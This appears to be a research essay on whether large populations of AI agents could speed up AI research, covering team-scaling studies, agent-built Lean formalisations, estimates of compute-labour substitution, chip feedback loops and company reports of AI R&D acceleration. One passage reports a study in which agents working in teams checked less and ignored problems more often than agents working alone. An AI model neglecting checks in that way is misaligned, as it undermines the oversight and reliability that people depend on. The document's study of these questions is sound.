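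Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in small teams of agents. They describe redundancy in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Either reading suggests a lot of overlap, even with only a few agents. They also tested teams that mixed models. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. Variety did not make up for weaker members in this test, which covered only 13 combinations on one set of tasks.

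According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they use each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived equals without a clear hierarchy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than agents working alone, and that naming one agent as the safety lead helped.

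### Two very large proofs

Formalisation means rewriting a mathematical proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. It suits teams of agents unusually well, and some of the largest published examples of agents working together come from it.

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents, working under one researcher, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. They used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. People and agents can work on different branches at the same time. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

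Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens. By Chan and colleagues' measure, that equals 12,000 days of a researcher's work, or about 1,100 people working for eleven days. A few dozen agents can therefore count as more than a thousand human workers, so the number of agents in a test is a poor measure of how much labour went into it.

Axiom Math's larger project was to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The company gave the agents a plan with 108 milestones. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*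 (2026) reports that the system split this plan into about 380 small tasks.

A theorem's statement specifies exactly what an agent must prove, and the computer checks the proof. Other agents can use the theorem without reading the proof or trusting its author. They can even use it while it is still being proved, as long as the statement does not change. This removes much of the need for discussion and stops an error in one proof from spreading to the rest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof has no unproved steps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

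Both teams also started with a proof that people had already found. The plan for Fermat's Last Theorem closely follows Andrew Wiles's original argument, so the agents did not have to work out how to divide an unsolved problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

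Axiom's agents had to depart from the plan. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems, which they avoided by taking another route. Huxiu says the repair required a new theorem, developed with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts in the field. The project credits 31 people, so the agents' output doesn't show what agents could do alone.

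Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with far more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the run took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original eleven days. But the model and software also changed between the runs, so nobody can tell how much of the speedup came from using more agents.

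Most questions in AI research can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. A test can show that a program runs faster, which is one reason to expect many copies of an AI to help improve inference efficiency. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is promising, or whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same divide in the company's own work, where Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

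### Naam's case against a million agents

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that enormous numbers of agents would produce an intelligence explosion. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they help much less with harder problems, where the measured gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs unless agents become much better at dividing problems.

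He supports this by comparing measured gains with those that forecasters assume. He scales each curve so that going from one agent to ten counts as one unit of gain, then extends the curves to a billion agents. At that point, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the measurements.

The shape of the curves can account for much of such a gap. If the gain from going from one agent to ten is one unit, a billion agents gain nine units when every tenfold increase adds the same amount, and about 14,600 when gains follow the research equation with a λ of 0.5. Experiments with a hundred agents or fewer can't show which shape holds at a billion. Naam acknowledges that data are scarce and says he would revise his view as new evidence comes in.

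By distinguishing speed from intelligence, Naam also concedes more than he seems to intend, because the parameter λ is itself about speed. If a company's current model could find the next thousand efficiency improvements, more copies would find them sooner, and the compute saved would run still more copies. This would be true even if no group of copies could solve a problem too hard for one. Naam's evidence matters most once those improvements run out and progress depends on ideas that no copy is likely to have. It is a good argument that adding copies alone will not take an intelligence explosion very far, but it does not show that λ is small for work the copies can already do.

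The measured gains may also grow. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams of agents rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that companies will train models for teamwork instead. A model that has practised dividing work might get much more out of a large group. This is a prediction, though, and the strongest evidence for it so far is hard to interpret. The economics writer Noah Smith notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents (10,000, according to VentureBeat) with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If they are right, a swarm has already helped with a very hard problem, but we can't tell what fewer agents would have achieved without a comparison run.

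### From eight agents to a million

Even if teams of AI agents work best with seven or eight members, a much larger population could still be useful. A company with a million copies of an AI could divide them into 125,000 teams of eight, provided it had 125,000 separate problems worth working on. The parallelisation ceiling therefore depends at least as much on the supply of problems as on the best team size.

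The formalisations give a rough idea of how many parts one project can have. Axiom's 380 tasks would have occupied about 3,000 agents if eight had worked on each task at the same time. The Fermat project's 29,500 theorems could have occupied one agent each if somebody had written all the statements in advance. A company would need about 34 projects of that size to keep a million agents busy. That may be possible in AI research, but its projects rarely come with a complete plan, and agents waiting for an experiment cannot continue as if they already knew the result.

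Most of the studies of small teams do not measure λ because they hold total compute fixed. The robot experiment comes closer to measuring it, but a λ of 0.74 for four agents is little help in predicting what a million would do. To estimate λ for larger groups, researchers would need to run, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same research problem with the same model and software.

The tokens for such a test would be affordable. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens of the first Fermat run would cost about $240,000, not counting input. If four groups each used that many, the output would cost about $1 million, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in a day. Running the agents' experiments would cost extra, and in METR's work on the speedrun, the experiments cost more than the tokens.

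## Compute for experiments and the supply of chips

An AI researcher who thinks of a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 such experiments a week, and its AI researchers come up with 100 ideas a week worth testing. If better software lets the company run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, they may produce 1,000 ideas a week, but 900 of those will have to wait. Some companies may already have more ideas than they can test. One of five human researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that compute already held up experiments and that a backlog was waiting to run.

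### What σ-compute measures

Extra copies can still help if they make better use of the 100 experiments. Compute-labour substitution, or σ-compute, measures how easily more research labour makes up for a lack of experiment compute. Economists usually define it with this formula, in which compute and labour both start at 1 and are equally important at the start:

research effort = (½ × compute^s + ½ × labour^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

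When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if the company adds labour while its experiment compute stays fixed.

| σ-compute | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
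| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If σ is 0.1, extra researchers are nearly useless unless the company also gets more compute, whereas at 2 they can replace most of the missing compute. Any value below 1 puts a limit on research effort, but at 0.9 the limit is so high that progress could speed up enormously before the limit mattered.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this implies for a software intelligence explosion. In terms of the difficulty parameter β and the returns to research r, the conditions are:

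- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simplest model.
- If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition is implausible, because a fixed human staff would then have produced an explosion without any help from AI. The condition for σ = 1 is also hard to meet. If labour's share is one third, r has to be above 3, but OpenAI's r, counting staff and compute, would be about 2 if training efficiency grew tenfold a year.

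### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ-compute from what companies bought when prices changed. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. In their model,

compute per employee is proportional to (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is 0, the company buys no more compute per employee. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much, and if σ is 2.58, six times as much.

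They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The data begin in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and all end in 2024. In the baseline version of the model, σ is estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and 100 times the labour would raise research effort about 35-fold in the formula above.

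The baseline treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year, though an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a frontier version, in which researchers need experiments near the size of the company's leading models. The compute input becomes the number of such experiments the company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

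An invented example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying six times as much research compute per employee. In the baseline version, this is a very strong response to the lower price, so σ is 2.58. Suppose the company's leading model also takes six times as much compute to train. An experiment at that size then costs three times as much, but the number of experiments per employee stays the same despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

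The estimates depend heavily on how each company's research compute is measured, and the data for this are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the frontier version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments at one third of a training run, so only the size of the staff can vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

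They also argue in its favour that adding training compute to the calculation should not change σ if the baseline were correct, yet it changes σ completely. This would be good evidence if they had measured research compute separately, but they calculated it from training compute, so adding training compute could change σ even if the baseline were correct.

The baseline estimate also has problems. With a different method of calculating the price of compute, σ falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1, while the baseline is above it. On data from 2020 onward, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out values below 1. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. None of the companies has ever multiplied its research labour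 by 100 without buying more chips, so even perfect data would require a long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right, since the findings leave σ-compute almost as uncertain as it was before.

### Copies or experiments

The calculations so far take experiment compute as given, but a company could run fewer experiments and use the freed chips to run more AI researchers. How many chips it should move depends on σ-compute.

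Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If σ is 1 and AI copies supply all the labour, the company would progress fastest by giving 55 percent of its research chips to copies and 45 percent to experiments. If it gave copies only 6 percent, the share in Dean's forecast, it would progress at about 41 percent of that speed.

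A 6 percent share makes more sense if σ is close to 0. Suppose each copy can work productively only if it has 15 times as much compute for experiments as it needs to run. The company then does best to use one sixteenth of its chips, or about 6 percent, to run copies. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run a copy, the freed chips support only 3 percent more copies, because each added copy also needs compute for experiments. In the simple argument from numbers, the same improvement would double the population.

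Additional copies of an AI researcher may slow research down if their ideas are no better than those already waiting to be tested. Suppose one idea in 100 works and a company can test 100 a week, so it finds one improvement a week on average. If it gives half its chips to new copies that cannot tell good ideas from bad ones, it can run only 50 tests a week and finds an improvement every two weeks. But the copies can speed research up if they produce more ideas and choose well among them. Suppose they produce 1,000 ideas a week and rank all ten good ones in the top 100. By testing 50 of those 100, the company finds five improvements a week on average.

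Tadepalli also points out that AI labour makes experiment compute more valuable, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them. He thinks this strengthens the case for rules that restrict research compute.

### How companies divide their compute

Company accounts show how much compute goes to research and how much to customers. Epoch AI compiled these figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

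| Spending in 2025 | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute to serve customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (includes other costs) | $48 million | $72 million |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. The paper reports similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These proportions are far from the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. An error of the same factor every year would not affect their estimates of σ, but a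 ratio that changed over time could.

The most important figure for the argument from numbers is the share of research compute used to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share in mid-September 2026. Two days after the date of their paper, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

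That figure suggests that most of Anthropic's research compute still went to work that people directed. It may not be the share spent on running copies, because "AI-driven research" could include the experiments that AI agents start and could exclude agents that assist with research led by people.

### Five researchers imagine abundant labour

Forethought's interviewers asked five researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies to imagine having 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. This is the same 900-fold jump in labour as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

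The researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress overall, and how much faster experiments would finish if the copies removed all bugs, designed experiments better or ran them at a smaller scale wherever possible.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than from no bugs | more than from no bugs |
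| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | a "massive" gain |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink, with three years of progress taking about four months but ten years of progress taking three or four years. Researcher 1 expected it to grow, from 1.5-fold over the first three years of progress to threefold over thirty years.

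Forethought summarises the overall estimates from the interviews as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If progress rises with a fixed power of labour, a 900-fold increase in labour produces this speed-up when the power is between 0.10 and 0.44. For a rough comparison, staff account for 25 to 41 percent of what Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spend on staff and research compute together. If σ is 1, these shares are also the powers, ignoring duplicated work, and 900 times the labour would make progress about 5 to 16 times as fast. Greenblatt's power of 0.55 would make it 42 times as fast, about twice the highest estimate.

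The interviews and the budgets agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both are weak evidence. Forethought found the researchers through personal contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. The scenario also gave the copies their own compute on top of the company's usual supply, so the researchers didn't have to consider how many experiments the copies would displace. With a fixed stock of chips, the speed-up would be smaller.

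### Getting more from each experiment

The five researchers disagreed widely about how much small experiments could help. Researcher 3 thought that using them wherever possible would make experimental work ten times as fast, while Researcher 1 expected a 5 percent gain. Small experiments usually take longer to program than to run, so a company with plenty of AI labour could do many more of them. The benefit depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in a large model.

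Whitfill and Wu's frontier version accounts for researchers learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full size, the company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute it would have used for one. A one-time gain, even one this large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To sustain acceleration, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

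Some discoveries are very hard to make at small scale. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-4. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10 percent of the compute in a small training run, but in a run 100,000 times larger it might make training four times as efficient. A researcher who saw only the small run might discard the idea.

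Davidson concludes that such algorithms make an explosion only slightly less likely. He thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, so later gains from larger models do little to inflate the estimates. This is a good answer to the worry that past progress has been miscounted, but it doesn't help a researcher with a small compute budget recognise the four-fold improvement.

AI researchers could also save compute by stopping unpromising experiments early and by checking the code before a run starts. One interviewee expected a significant gain from avoiding experiments that researchers realise, after seeing the results, tested the wrong thing. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI researchers might choose more of those. A third doubted there was much to gain, because good researchers already choose well and the results are noisy.

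Other improvements need few large experiments. Prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning (brief additional training for a particular purpose) use little compute compared with training a new model. Copies can also write training data for the next model. Improvements in inference efficiency often take little compute to test, so the number of copies could grow for some time without many large experiments.

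Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, reports a clarification that this total includes the later stages of training.

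This makes experiments near the size of leading models look more feasible than outsiders had assumed. Epoch AI estimated that 480,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, Anthropic's 1.2 million at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days, enough for about 90 full-size training runs a year if the chips did nothing else. The largest models may need more, because Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the 2026 models.

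Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with algorithms accounting for most of the improvement in models, because finding those algorithms may have required an enormous number of experiments that use compute. His account therefore supports the idea that software can improve very quickly, but not the idea that more copies of AI researchers could achieve this on their own.

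### When AI also improves the chips

New chips can run both copies and experiments, whereas better inference software only increases the number of copies. If a company doubles its chips and divides them as before, its labour and experiment compute both double. In the formula, research effort then doubles too, whatever the value of σ-compute. This does not hold if the company uses the new chips to train larger models, because in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version each useful experiment then needs more compute.

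The world's stock of chips is already growing for reasons that have nothing to do with AI researchers. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill ask what happens if AI speeds up that growth. They describe two feedback loops in addition to the one through software:

- In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines used in chip factories. Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers.
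- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories themselves, including the mines and transport that supply them. More factories make more chips, which run the AI that designs better robots.

Both loops are slower than the software loop. A new chip design takes months to introduce into a factory, and the factory then needs many more months to produce a large stock. New factories take years to build. Suppose factories make as much computing power in a year as the world already has, so that the stock would normally double in that year. If AI suddenly made every new chip twice as powerful, the stock would triple instead, which is only 50 percent more computing power than the world would otherwise have had.

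Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on their own employees. Chip research is harder to automate because experiments have to take place in the physical world and much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow.

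| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for the software and chip-technology loops together, and at about 90 percent when the chip-production loop is added. The estimate for chip technology relies on the very high returns to past hardware research. The estimate for chip production relies on a simpler argument, that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. These estimates are all rough judgments that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

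An intelligence explosion could therefore begin slowly, or begin with software, fade and resume later. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and a second acceleration follows once AI has improved chip production. A company short of compute for experiments would have good reason to use its AI workers to get more. One of Forethought's interviewees expected companies to use their abundant labour this way, partly by hiring out their agents for other work and buying chips with the proceeds.

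### How weak loops combine

Progress can accelerate when software and chips improve together, even if improvements in either one alone would not sustain it. Suppose AI does all the research on both, r is 0.6 in each field, and the need for experiments does not slow the work. The number of AI copies that can run is proportional to the quality of the software multiplied by the computing power of the chips. If research labour grows by 10 percent and only software improves, it improves by about 6 percent, which adds about 6 percent to the labour. The next round adds only about 3.6 percent, and the gains continue to shrink. If chips improve as well, both improve by about 6 percent, so labour grows by about 12 percent, then by about 14 percent in the next round. In this simple case, progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

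*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of such networks. In its model, progress in one field of research can raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to test this for a larger network. An analyst lists how strongly each input, such as software or training compute, speeds up the growth of every other input, then uses the list to calculate a single number for the combined strength of all the loops. The threshold for explosive growth is 1, as it is for r.

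In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The infinite result is an artefact of the equations, as in the software-only models, but the simulation shows how little automation outside software might be needed. The simulation lets hardware and the economy respond, so it is not evidence for a software intelligence explosion. Six years is long enough to design new chips and build factories for them, whereas many software-only scenarios last only months.

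The economic loop already operates within individual companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company reportedly raised its compute spending from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when leading developers can no longer grow faster than the chip industry, because even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years, and companies could continue their research on the chips they had.

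## What records from inside AI companies show

AI companies already use agents in their own research every day, and in 2026 several of them published figures on the results. The figures measure four different things:

- AI's share of code is the percentage of a company's new code that AI writes.
- Work per researcher is how much one person gets done with AI's help, compared with the same person without it.
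- The speed-up of research is how much faster the company finds better software.
- The speed-up of capability progress is how much faster its models improve, from better software and more compute together.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measures to report and the least informative. If AI writes 90 percent of a program that people would otherwise have written themselves, the company ends up with no more code than it would have had without AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware. In September the share was over 90 percent, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

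### What eight times the code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated by how much. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

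work per researcher = 8^0.5 = 2.83

If experiment compute stays the same, Greenblatt's formula raises this figure to the power of 0.55, which makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's calculation ends there, but it can be extended to capability progress, about half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software. If compute supplies the other half at its old pace, capabilities improve about 1.4 times as fast, the average of 1.77 and 1.

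| Quantity | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times |
| Work per researcher | 2.8 times |
| Pace of software research | 1.8 times |
| Pace of capability progress | 1.4 times |

Work per researcher, in the second row, hardly depends on task substitution (σ-task), here between code and a researcher's other work. It is between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ-task from 0.5 to 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for their other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast.

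Kwa points out that this stability is a coincidence of the number eight. It no longer holds. In its filing, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. With 45 in Kwa's equations, work per researcher is 3.7 times its old level if σ-task is 0.5 and 12 times if it is 2. Software research would be between two and four times as fast.

All of this holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate comes from ten people and is very uncertain. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

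Suppose AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming has almost no value. Eight times as much code would then include only 2.7 times as much useful code. Work per researcher would rise 1.6-fold, and research would be 1.3 times as fast. Kwa thinks errors this large are unlikely and estimates that work per researcher rises about 2.5-fold, but he notes that others at METR disagree.

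Surveys also suggest that AI speeds up people's tasks more than it increases the value of their work. In a survey by METR, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even those answers may be too high, since in METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent while they believed it had sped them up by about 20 percent.

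A new trial could settle this, and METR began one in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it gave unreliable results because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who refused probably gain the most from AI, so their absence would make the measured speed-up too low.

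### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on capability progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team saw data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and drew on about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

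METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026).

METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. The last column of the table applies that guess to each result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, for example, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast.

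| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI, at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR offers two explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Only the first explanation would mean that some of the doubling never happened.

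The estimate also depends on the choice of trend line. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redraws METR's graph with a single jump when the Mythos models arrive and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, which fits quite well. METR argues against a jump with no acceleration, but a jump plus a milder acceleration is harder to rule out with so few models. A one-time jump would not build on itself as a feedback loop does.

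METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure about AI's role. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and it calls the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

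Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and some intermediate measurements. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

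The findings on bottlenecks matter most for the argument from numbers, but they are among the least visible. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so readers cannot tell whether METR looked at the supply of experiments, the length of training runs or the difficulty of coordinating agents, or how close any of these was to limiting progress. A year without a bottleneck would also be weak evidence about whether bottlenecks would limit a workforce a thousand times as large.

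Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of that document, the company put the factor just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. The agreement between the two estimates is only weak confirmation, since METR and Anthropic used much of the same data.

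### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The rise is striking even if the ratings are generous. But it is compatible with METR's finding that people still had to lead the most important parts of training, because Claude may have led a smaller share of the most important work.

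In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expects overall progress to increase less than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

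By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly objects to reading this as a threefold speed-up, because the figure doesn't measure whether the agents achieved anything. It also doesn't count human-equivalent workers, since an agent may do a week's programming in an hour or spend the hour on a failed attempt.

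OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents could now complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, so people probably still did much of the hardest work that would enlarge the AI population.

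Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index rose at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

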